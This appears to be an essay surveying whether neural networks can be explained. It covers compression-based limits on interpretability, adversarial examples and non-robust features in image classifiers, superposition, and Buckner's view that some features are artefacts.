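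The gap theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and its conclusion is weak because it concerns only "at least one input". Suppose a network reads ten bits and reports whether an odd number of them are 1, except on 20 randomly chosen inputs out of the 1,024 possible, where it gives the opposite answer. Any exact description has to identify the 20 exceptions, which roughly doubles the length of the program, but the one-line rule is still right on 98% of inputs. The theorem applies equally to this network, which a person could understand very well, and to one that memorised coin tosses.

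Rao also derives a minimum for the worst error a simpler explanation makes, but this is only the size of the smallest possible mistake on a single input. For a yes-or-no rule, an explanation that gives one wrong answer already has the worst possible error by this measure.

A second result concerns the number of inputs. Take a function whose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and whose output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. To describe it to within 0.1, divide the space of inputs into a grid of equal cells and record the function's value at the centre of each. The cells must be small enough that no point lies more than 0.1 from a centre:

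| Number of inputs | Cells along each side | Cells in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 10 | 16 | about 1.1 trillion |

In general, the length of this description grows like (L/δ)ᵈ log(L/δ), where L is the function's steepest slope, δ is the tolerated error, and d is the number of inputs. For a fixed number of inputs, greater accuracy lengthens the description by a manageable amount. With two inputs, for example, halving the tolerated error requires four times as many cells. Adding inputs lengthens the description much more, and even a small photograph has thousands of inputs.

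But the grid gives only an upper limit on how long a description needs to be. The average of ten numbers is a function of this kind, and describing it doesn't take a trillion cells. Rao states a matching lower limit for every such function, but a function that always outputs 0 is a counterexample, because a very short program describes it exactly. Some functions of this kind do need exponentially long descriptions. If a function can go slightly up or slightly down in each cell independently of the others, the counting argument applies to it just as it does to coin tosses. This leaves open whether a trained network computes a function like the average or one like the coin tosses.

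Real data also fill very little of the space. Almost every array of randomly coloured dots looks like static, and photographs are a tiny, highly structured minority. Rao measures this with the box-counting dimension, which describes how fast the number of boxes needed to cover a set grows as the boxes shrink. Halving the size of the boxes doubles the number needed to cover a line, which has dimension 1, and quadruples the number needed to cover a flat sheet, which has dimension 2. If an explanation has to be accurate only on average over the data that occur, the exponent d becomes the dimension of the data. Rao's example is a model with 1,000 inputs whose data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface. Halving the tolerated error then multiplies the length of the description by about 1,000, instead of by 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Even so, the last row of the table shows that ten dimensions are far too many for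 a person to cover cell by cell.

The third result compares explanations of the whole model with explanations of its behaviour near one input. For any length, the best local explanation is at least as accurate as the best global one, because the global one can also be used near that input. Rao argues that local explanations can be much shorter, with a length that grows only with the logarithm of L/δ and the size of the neighbourhood. His proof works for small neighbourhoods. If the output can't change by more than 0.1 within a certain distance of an input, then one number describes it there to within 0.1, and that number takes very few bits to write down. In a larger neighbourhood, the explanation would have to record a value for each of many smaller regions, and the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those values.

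Where the proof works, it supports a short, accurate statement such as "Near this photograph, the answer is always wolf". But that statement doesn't explain why the network answers "wolf" or what would make it answer "dog". A set of such statements covering every possible photograph would amount to the same enormous grid.

### Performance, faithfulness and length

None of these results depends on whether the model is any good. The informal argument does, since it infers that a network's rule is complicated from the fact that the network performs well in a complicated world. Suzuki and Wang make that connection precise. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once:

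- the system operates in a complex environment
- it performs well
- its explanation is completely faithful to its behaviour
- people can interpret the explanation.

They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. They assume that an interpretable explanation must be short, because people can read and remember only so much. They don't try to define interpretability further, because their argument needs only this assumption.

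They measure performance by perplexity, a standard score for language models, which is 1 divided by the probability that the system gave to the right output. Its logarithm, which we can call the surprise, is measured in bits. If the system gave the right output a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8 and the surprise is 3 bits. They measure the complexity of the environment by C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that produces the right output y when it receives the input x. If E is the length of the explanation in bits, then for every system, input and output,

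surprise + E + 2 log₂(E + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system or the input. Averaging both sides over the environment gives the same inequality for average surprise, average length and average complexity.

The proof uses the explanation to send a message. Suppose Ana and Ben both have the question, and Ana wants to send Ben the right answer in as few bits as possible. She first sends him the explanation. Ben can then calculate the probability the system gives each answer, so they can agree on short codes for likely answers and long codes for unlikely ones. A standard method, Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, gives each answer a code at most 4 bits longer than its surprise. Ana then sends the code for the right answer, and Ben decodes it. The explanation and the code, plus some fixed decoding software, form a program that produces the answer, so together they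 can't be shorter than the shortest program that does so. The logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the explanation ends and the code begins, and the constant covers the software.

Suppose the question is "What number is printed on this certificate?", and the answer is a string of 1,000 random digits, which takes about 3,322 bits to specify. Ignoring the constant and the logarithmic term, three possible systems compare as follows:

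| System | Surprise (bits) | Shortest possible explanation (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always gives the right number | 0 | 3,322 |
| Gives the first 500 digits and guesses the rest | 1,661 | 1,661 |
| Guesses every digit | 3,322 | 0 |

A system in a complex environment can have a short explanation if it handles the complexity badly. For example, "it guesses" fully explains a system that only guesses. But the explanation must include whatever irregular details the system gets right. This is a precise version of Lillicrap and Kording's point.

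However, the limit is much lower than the informal argument suggests, because it applies to one input at a time. Suzuki and Wang conclude that the result also holds for the whole system, since an explanation of the whole system must be at least as long as its explanation for any single input, apart from a constant. This is correct, but it doesn't raise the limit. No answer needs a program much longer than itself, because a program can contain the answer and print it. If a chatbot's answers are a page long, the minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation is at most about a page, which anyone can read. If a medical classifier answers only yes or no, C(y | x) is about one bit and the theorem sets no minimum.

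The same proof gives a much stronger result if Ana has to send the answers to many questions at once. She sends one explanation of the whole system, followed by a code for each answer. Together, the explanation and codes must be at least as long as the shortest program that turns all the questions into all the answers. For the network that memorised 1,048,576 coin tosses, the surprise is zero every time, so the explanation must be about a million bits long. The pessimistic argument depends on conclusions like this. For an image classifier or a language model, the limit depends on whether all the right answers follow from something much shorter than the answers.

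Nobody knows whether learned rules have a short description. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program can produce good text, and point out that computers could not generate text well before large language models. They say the four conditions would no longer conflict if someone wrote a short program that generated text as well as these models do. The history is evidence for their hypothesis, because many able people looked for such a program for a long time. But it only covers programs that people could think of and write by hand, and failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists.

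### Learned rules are not random rules

The counting argument is about rules picked at random. As with the table of coin tosses, seeing some of such a rule's answers doesn't help a network predict the rest. If a network saw 200 of a rule's 1,024 answers and got the other 824 right, the rule could not be random. You could reproduce the whole table from the 200 answers, the training program and the random numbers that set the initial weights, and the answers would take up 200 bits instead of 1,024.

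The shortest description of a trained network can be no longer than its training program and training data combined, because running the program on the data reproduces the weights. This limit is low for the network that learned modular addition from 30% of the possible pairs, and the actual rule is even shorter. For a large language model, the limit is high because the training data is an enormous collection of text, so its rule could still be too long for a person to understand, like the customs tariff.

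A network can also be baffling when the upper limit on the length of its shortest description is very low. For example, a network can learn a board game by playing against itself, starting with random weights and the rules of the game. The rules, the training program and the starting number for its random choices might fill a few thousand lines of code, and running that code would reproduce all the finished network's weights. The network is therefore simple by Kolmogorov's measure, even if it has a hundred million weights. Yet someone who had read the code would have no idea why the network prefers one move to another. To find out, they would have to carry out the training, which might involve millions of games.

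This happens because Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, a limitation that Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. Optimists therefore can't use a low Kolmogorov complexity as evidence that people could understand a network. It is also wrong for pessimists to attribute all the complexity of learned rules to a complicated world, because a network may learn a complex rule for playing a board game whose own rules fit on a page.

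Complete faithfulness is also a strict requirement. We don't expect an explanation of how a car works to predict every vibration of the engine. Suzuki and Wang prove nothing about slightly unfaithful explanations, which they leave to future work. Rao defines the relevant quantity, the length of the shortest explanation that keeps the error below a given level, but nobody can calculate it for a real network.

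Whether people can understand a rule depends on how quickly its shortest description shrinks as they tolerate more error. For most rules with ten inputs, an exact description takes about 1,024 bits, and one that may be wrong a tenth of the time still takes at least 544. For the odd-number rule with 20 exceptions, tolerating errors in 2% of cases cuts the length roughly in half and leaves a single clear sentence. The complexity gap theorem determines the length only when no error is allowed. Two networks could have equally long exact descriptions even though one has an excellent summary and the other has none, and no theorem here determines which kind training tends to produce.

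The total length of a rule also does not show how it divides into parts. A large dictionary contains more than anyone can memorise, but a reader needs only one entry at a time, and each entry makes sense without most of the others. A much shorter rule can be harder to follow if every part depends on all the others. ARC's network was hard to follow for this reason, even though its 432 weights fit easily on one page.

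### Short descriptions that nobody understands

The argument so far has assumed that understanding a rule requires a short description of it. Some researchers equate the two. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, said that "comprehension is compression". If he were right, finding a network's shortest description would be the same as understanding it.

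Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue against this with an example from astronomy. Johannes Kepler reduced Tycho Brahe's two decades of planetary observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating its most common terms. Both are compression, but only Kepler's helps anyone work out where Venus will be next month. In their view, every compression exploits some regularity, and it matters where that regularity lies. Kepler used one in the motion of the planets, while the stenographer used one in Brahe's notation. Similarly, an engineer can shrink a file of network weights with ordinary compression software and learn nothing about how the network recognises a dog.

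Even a description that captures the right subject can be too compact to understand. Queloz and Beckmann take an example from Humphreys, who used it in 1993 to question whether greater unification always brings greater understanding. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". One is enough: A ↑ B, which means "not both A and B". "Not A" becomes A ↑ A, and "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). In 1917 Jean Nicod showed that the whole logic of these connectives follows from a single axiom:

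(A ↑ (B ↑ C)) ↑ ((D ↑ (D ↑ D)) ↑ ((E ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ E) ↑ (A ↑ E))))

A common alternative has three axioms, in which → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Without the brackets, Nicod's axiom has 23 symbols and the other three axioms have 27 in total. (Each system also needs a rule for drawing inferences.) With a little practice, a student can see why the last of the three must be true. For example, if no fire means no smoke, then smoke means fire. Very few people could look at Nicod's axiom and see why it must be true, or even what it means.

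A defender of Chaitin's slogan can reply that Nicod's axiom is not the better compression. Queloz and Beckmann measure compression by adding the length of a model to the length of the data described using it. Nicod's system shortens the axioms by a few symbols but lengthens the statements written in it by many more. For example, "A if and only if B" becomes (A ↑ B) ↑ ((A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B)), with six letters instead of two. By this measure, the system makes the total description of everyday reasoning longer, although it remains a real discovery about logic itself.

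The reply has some merit, but Kolmogorov complexity still doesn't measure what people can understand. The program that trains a network to play a board game reproduces every move exactly, so there are no leftover data to describe. The difficulty is all in running the program, and neither length measures that. People often understand a subject better from a longer account, which is why textbooks are longer than the axioms they teach. Likewise, the best explanation of a network may be much longer than the minimum, as long as a person can still read and use it.

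Queloz and Beckmann also offer a reason why learned rules are so hard to describe. People have to show others that they know what they are doing, and they have to teach it, so human understanding tends towards a few principles that one person can state to another. Training a network only to predict accurately creates no such pressure. They expect it to produce "opaque understanding", a model that predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. Weight decay favours one kind of simplicity, small weights, and it helped to remove the memorised answers in the modular addition network, but a network with small weights can still be very hard to explain.

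This explains well why a network's weights are so hard to read. It is weaker support for the claim that no readable account of them exists, since Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions was also long and hard to summarise until Kepler found that the planets' orbits are ellipses.

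## The view that networks detect real patterns people cannot see

Even a short rule could be impossible to understand if it depends on features that people cannot perceive. The main evidence that ordinary networks use such features comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered or constructed to make a network give an answer that looks plainly wrong to people. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known one, an altered photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, recognised the panda in the original photograph. The researchers changed the photograph's colour values by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The new picture looks identical to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon.

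They found the right changes by keeping the weights fixed, working out how the error would change if each colour value grew slightly, and moving every value by the same tiny amount in whichever direction increased the error. This reverses the training method, which adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because a network adds up many of them. Suppose a unit takes in all 150,528 colour values of a 224 by 224 pixel image, and its weights are all about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Raising one value by 0.007 if its weight is positive, or lowering it by 0.007 if its weight is negative, adds only 0.00007 to the unit's sum. Doing this to every value adds 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5, which could easily change the network's answer. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.03.

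### Why overfitting does not explain them

An early explanation was that networks overfit, meaning they learn accidental details of their training examples. If so, two networks trained on different examples would learn different details, and an image altered to fool one should rarely fool the other.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", tested this with handwritten digits. They divided 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained one network on the first half, another with layers of different sizes on the same half, and a third on the other half. Then they altered a separate set of test images until the first network got every one wrong, and showed these images to the other two:

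| Change to the test images | Errors, same half, different layers | Errors, other half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest alterations that fool the first network | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of about the same strength | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| The same alterations, made about 1.6 times stronger | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of that strength | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The alterations cause far fewer errors when the training examples change, so overfitting may partly explain their effect. But it can't explain why they still cause 16 times as many errors as random noise in a network that shares no training images with the first.

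The different networks must have something in common. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they shared a weakness, having failed to learn the concepts behind the labels and built only a "Potemkin village", a façade that holds up on ordinary images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the networks had all learned the same real patterns, which people don't notice.

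### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define these patterns for a task with two classes. For example, the label y could be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. E stands for the average over the data.

- A feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ greater than 0. High values of f then tend to go with cats and low values with dogs.
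- It is robustly useful if E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ greater than 0, where the minimum is over all permitted alterations δ, such as those too small for people to notice.
- It is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition for some ρ clearly above 0 but does not meet the second for any γ, even 0.

Two features that each equal 1 or −1 and match the label 90% of the time have the same usefulness, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One might depend on the shape of the ears. If no permitted alteration can shift it by more than 0.1, its worst-case average is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so it is robust. The other might add up faint differences across thousands of pixels. If a permitted alteration can shift it by 3, its worst-case average is 0.8 − 3 = −2.2, so someone who alters the images can make it indicate the wrong animal.

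Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two features, because using either one reduces the error. *Adversarial training* discourages the use of non-robust features by measuring the error on each image after the permitted change that increases it most. On this account, an adversarial example reverses the non-robust features and leaves the ears unchanged.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

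If adversarial alterations contain real signs of the new class, a network should be able to learn the class from the alterations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this prediction on two datasets: CIFAR-10, small pictures in ten classes such as birds and ships, and Restricted ImageNet, larger photographs of animals in nine groups.

They trained a network on the original images. They picked a new label for each image and altered the image very slightly until the network gave that label. To a person, the altered images look like ordinary pictures with the wrong labels. They then trained a second network from scratch on this set alone and tested it on unaltered images.

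In one version they picked the new labels at random. In the other they moved every class to the next one on the list, so that pictures of birds had the label "cat" and pictures of cats had the label "deer". The new networks gave the correct label for ordinary images this often:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
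| Altered images, next class's label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet scores are harder to interpret, because 118 of the 203 categories in the nine groups are types of dog. If the test images are spread evenly over the categories, a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58%.

The 43.7% is the most striking figure, because a person who learned from that training set would call every bird a cat and get every test image wrong. The network made this kind of mistake on only 16.2% of the images. It therefore relied more on the invisible alterations, which matched the labels, than on the visible animals, which contradicted them.

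The researchers repeated the procedure using an adversarially trained network to guide the alterations. Such a network largely ignores non-robust features, so the alterations should contain few of them. This time the new network gave the next class's label for 65.5% of ordinary images and the correct label for only 5.8%, much as a person would.

The random-label result is weaker evidence than it looks. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the alterations might also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Random labels are otherwise unrelated to the visible features, so a network could learn from this slight strengthening. Goh trained a simple classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, it scored 23.5% on ordinary images, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing. After training on the images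 with the next class's label, it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, so he found no sign of the problem there.

### Removing the invisible features

In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training data. Nobody can list these features, so they again used an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image, adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activity in the network's last hidden layer as the training image, and gave it the training image's label. The features that the adversarially trained network used were as informative as before, while any others came from the random image and had nothing to do with the label.

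They then trained an ordinary network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a second set of images using a normally trained network as the guide. Here are the scores on CIFAR-10 test images, first unaltered and then with adversarial alterations of two sizes:

| Training | Unaltered | Smaller alterations | Larger alterations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
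| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the stripped images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Changing only the training data made a network far harder to fool, though adversarial training worked better. This is one reason Ilyas and colleagues say that non-robust features are in the data. If the weakness came entirely from the training method or the network's design, removing those features from the images would not have helped.

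Another reason is that the features learned from altered images predicted the labels of images that were not used to make the altered ones. The network trained with the next class's labels scored 44% even on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected later.

The idea also explains why one adversarial example can fool many networks. The researchers altered images to fool one type of network and trained five other types on them. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples, as we'd expect if they pick up the same features as the first network.

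The type of network may matter as well as the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that a useful non-robust feature could exist in a set of images but be learnable only by certain types of network.

### Does one network leak its knowledge to the next?

The online journal *Distill* published several replies to the experiments. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the alterations were not needed. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, until it classified about 63% of test images correctly, and then used it to label all 50,000 training images. He discarded every image it labelled correctly, which left 18,768 unaltered images, all with wrong labels. A new network trained only on these classified 49.7% of ordinary test images correctly.

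Wallace attributes this to information in the labels about the network that produced them. Researchers often train one network to imitate another's outputs, a technique called distillation, and he showed that it works even when every output is wrong. In one example, a network that could read handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labeled an 8. A second network, trained only on these labeled pictures, then read 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly.

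Engstrom and colleagues replied that distillation describes their result rather than offering an alternative explanation for it. The second network can have a different design from the first, so it must be learning features rather than simply copying weights. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse in a field "frog" because the background is green. A new network trained on such labels would learn to associate green with frogs, which often helps it recognize real frogs even though the horse was mislabeled.

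This reply seems correct, because the final test used images that were new to both networks. Wallace also gave an example in which a small network memorised random labels for 32 points. A second network, trained only on altered points that the first got wrong, reproduced those labels for 23 of the original 32. So a leak can pass on memorised random labels. But these would not help a network label new photographs, so whatever leaked in the CIFAR-10 experiment must have included something true of birds and ships in general.

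Wallace's results do show that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of invisible features, because a network may be learning from something easy to see, such as a green background. The evidence that the features are invisible comes from the tiny size of the alterations and the version of the experiment in which the visible animals pointed to the wrong label.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives evidence for both sides. Nakkiran searched for alterations that fooled one network but not ten others trained for the same task. These alterations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard kind. He then repeated the experiment using the next class as each image's label. The network trained on his altered images got 2.5% of ordinary images right, compared with 23.7% for one trained on standard adversarial examples.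 For one network's wrong answers to teach another, the alterations therefore have to contain something that generalises.

But Nakkiran's alterations are also adversarial examples, and they contain no useful features. He also trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule for this task could withstand alterations that shift every pixel nearly halfway from black to white. But the network memorised the wrong labels, and alterations about a hundredth as large then reversed nearly all its answers. The old explanation, overfitting, is right in this case. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that such cases exist and said they had never meant to deny it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

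### Are the patterns superficial?

Another reply in *Distill* accepted that networks use hidden patterns but said this was already well known. Networks learn any superficial correlation that helps them on their training data, and they fail when the correlation changes. Adversarial examples are the worst case of such a change. In one experiment the reply described, researchers filtered photographs until only the finest detail remained. The filtered images looked plain grey to people, yet networks trained on them picked the right label from 1,000 options about half the time.

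Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as another case of networks learning from data that looks meaningless to people. They agreed that researchers should also study changes other than tiny alterations. A network can be robust to one kind of change and not another. For example, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%.

Whether the patterns deserve the word "superficial" depends on what it means. If it means that a pattern stops working when conditions change, researchers can measure it. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, did this for five kinds of medical image. They first repeated the experiment with altered images and random labels. The new networks scored 59.24% on microscope images of tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where it would give 50%. (Goh's warning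 about random labels applies to these figures.)

Mouton and colleagues then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. On retinal scans, the ordinary network scored 82.90% and the adversarially trained one 72.60%. When the scans were degraded with blur, noise and similar changes, the ordinary network scored 27.72% and the adversarially trained one 60.90%. The pattern was similar for every kind of image except chest X-rays. In these tests, non-robust features seem to help when new images resemble the training images and do harm when they don't, which makes the features real but unreliable. The researchers used small networks and images of 32 by 32 pixels, and they haven't yet tested images from other hospitals.

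Non-robust features can also mislead a network on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared normally and adversarially trained versions of one network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The normal version was right and the adversarially trained version wrong on 10% of them, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. When the researchers removed fine detail from the photographs in this second group, the normal version got 31.8% of them right. Part of this gain may mean little, because the researchers had picked photographs that the normal version got wrong, so its score could only go up. They also found a similar split with vision transformers, which apply the design behind today's language models to images, so the disagreement is not limited to older kinds of network.

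### In the data, or in the way networks learn?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions whether non-robust features belong to the data in the way that ears and tails do. Ilyas and colleagues had trained all their networks to predict labels. Li and colleagues tried methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features were much less useful to these networks, while robust features remained useful. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

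This weakens the claim that any good learner would find these correlations. The correlations could still be real, because a pattern can predict the label "cat" well without helping anyone fill in a missing part of a cat.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a more fundamental alternative, which is that adversarial examples result from superposition. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a pattern of activity that overlaps slightly with the others. Normally only a few features are active, so the overlaps do little harm. But suppose one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. Raising each of the 50 by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the first feature, which could be enough to make the network respond as if that feature were present.

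If this is how adversarial examples work, the invisible pattern in the altered panda image could be a jumble of small effects on many possibly familiar features, rather than a sign of gibbons that people have overlooked. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can still learn from altered images because the patterns added to them contain traces of useful computations.

To test the link between superposition and adversarial examples, Gorton and Lewis trained tiny networks to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more overlap between features were generally easier to fool, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces overlap. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into a few dictionary items, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained versions more accurately, as expected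 if those versions have less overlap. This is good evidence that superposition contributes to adversarial examples. But Gorton and Lewis did not test their explanation of how networks learn from images with wrong labels, which is the result that matters most here. They also say that researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples.

### Invisible does not mean unlearnable

The experiments on CIFAR-10 give strong evidence that features people don't notice in photographs can predict the right answer for new ones. If a network relies on such features, an explanation that mentions only ears and tails is unfaithful to it, however sensible it sounds. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people who want explanations that are both meaningful and faithful will have to change how they train networks. One such change, adversarial training, lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images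 from about 95% to 91%. It also produces a different network, so explaining that network doesn't explain the original.

Brittleness doesn't make a feature incomprehensible, although "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes non-robust features as "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". For example, anyone who can count can understand the feature "has an odd number of bright dots". That feature is very brittle, because if one dot is just short of counting as bright, an imperceptible change to it reverses the answer.

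The definition of a non-robust feature depends on how well it predicts and how small a change can reverse it, not on whether people could learn it with instruments and practice. For example, boosting the contrast makes the fine detail in the filtered grey photographs visible, much as a meter for red light would help the growers who see only in grey. People would still have to learn which parts of that detail indicate a cat. None of the experiments described here tried to teach people a non-robust feature, so they can't show that people are unable to learn one. In other studies, people have correctly guessed the labels that networks give to adversarial images more often than they would by chance.

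Teaching these features could still be very hard. Zhang and colleagues took the fine detail from photographs that had misled a network and added it to photographs the network normally classified correctly. The network repeated its earlier mistake in only 0.17% of cases. If the effect of the detail depends so heavily on the rest of the picture, a teacher may have no separate pattern to point to.

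## The view that some inscrutable features are artefacts of the network

Critics of neural networks took non-robust features for accumulated noise, while Ilyas and colleagues, whose networks learned from images with apparently wrong labels, took them for real patterns in the data. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that the debate about adversarial examples has overlooked a third possibility, that at least some of these features are artefacts. Artefacts are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument, in this case the network, interacts with the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. Someone on the platform could use the drop to tell, correctly every time, that the train has just gone by, and still be wrong to think that the horn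 changed its note.

If he is right, a feature's success in predicting labels on new images is not enough to show that it is a real pattern, because artefacts can predict well too.

### Patterns that an instrument adds

The change in the train's pitch is the Doppler effect. Suppose the horn sounds at 400 cycles a second, the train moves at 30 metres a second, and sound travels at 340 metres a second. As the train approaches, each sound wave starts a little closer to the listener than the last, so the listener hears 400 × 340/(340 − 30) = 439 cycles a second. Once the train has passed, the listener hears 400 × 340/(340 + 30) = 368. Neither is the horn's true pitch, but someone who knows what causes the shift can use the two pitches to calculate the train's speed, which is 340 × (439 − 368)/(439 + 368), or about 30 metres a second. Weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in a similar way.

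Buckner's next case is closer to a neural network, because the pattern comes from a calculation. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the series is

(4/π) × (sin x + (sin 3x)/3 + (sin 5x)/5 + …)

Adding more waves brings the total closer to the signal almost everywhere. But just after each upward jump, the total rises too high:

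| Number of waves | Highest value (should be 1) | Distance of the peak from the jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.273 | 25% of a cycle |
| 5 | 1.182 | 5% |
| 25 | 1.179 | 1% |
| 125 | 1.179 | 0.2% |

This overshoot is the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding more waves moves it closer to the jump, but no finite number of them removes it. The overshoot is a good guide to where the jump is, but it overstates the signal's value there by about 18%. Buckner imagines someone analysing the electrical signal from a heart. The overshoot might help them tell the phases of a heartbeat apart, but using its height to calibrate a pacemaker could cause a serious mistake.

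Neural networks are already known to produce one artefact. Many early image generators left a faint checkerboard pattern on their pictures. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced the pattern to the step that enlarges a small image by painting a square patch for each of its points. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, they cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on, so pixels 3 and 5 are painted twice while pixels 4 and 6 are painted once. In two dimensions, some pixels are painted four times and others once. Training could in principle find weights that even this out, but it rarely does so completely. The checkerboard appeared even in networks with random weights, before any training. It disappeared when the researchers enlarged the image by repeating pixels and then applied the network's filter.

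The same uneven overlap can affect image classifiers, making some pixels count for much more than their neighbours for no reason to do with the picture. Odena and colleagues suggested that this might make adversarial examples worse, but didn't investigate it.

### Green, grue and where features come from

Buckner connects adversarial examples to Nelson Goodman's version of an old philosophical problem, how to choose which patterns to trust. Something is "grue" if it is green before 2100 or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second claim implies that emeralds will be blue in 2101. Nobody takes that claim seriously, and Goodman asked what justifies rejecting it.

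Whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words people start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to distrust it. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before 2100 or green after it, would have to define "green" as "grue before 2100 or bleen after it". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their habits of classifying things, which might be an accident of history.

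The philosopher W. V. Quine replied in 1969 that the preference comes from evolution. People notice some similarities and not others because noticing those helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. This gives people some reason to trust the features that seem natural to them. But Quine considered these features only a starting point, and expected mature sciences to replace them with whichever features support the most successful theories.

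A similar puzzle arises with a classifier's training data. The shape of the ears and a faint pattern across thousands of pixels may both fit the label "cat" on every training image, and indicate different labels only when someone alters an image. People judge by the ears. Buckner points out that non-robust features are unnatural in Quine's sense, because an adversarial alteration by definition changes the network's answer but not a person's. But Quine's argument doesn't show that unnatural features are bad for science. Networks give science a different set of features to start from, one that human evolution did not restrict. Buckner thinks Quine would probably accept those features if they allowed better prediction and control.

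This is most convincing in subjects that never mattered to people's ancestors, such as particle physics or protein folding, where evolution gives no particular reason to trust human instincts. It is weaker for photographs of animals, because evolution tested human vision over a very long time and in all kinds of light and weather, whereas ordinary training tests a network's features on one collection of images. Buckner also warns that if people could never grasp the new features, even with special training or augmented-reality headsets, explanations that use them would probably never give anyone the feeling of understanding that many philosophers regard as the goal of science.

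### Colours that birds see

A feature isn't necessarily an artefact just because people can't perceive it. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor, but many animals have four. A patch of feathers that looks dull to a person may look striking to another bird, and may be the main attraction of a mating display. Buckner calls these extra colours real patterns in the feathers. A biologist who left them out could fail to explain why the display works.

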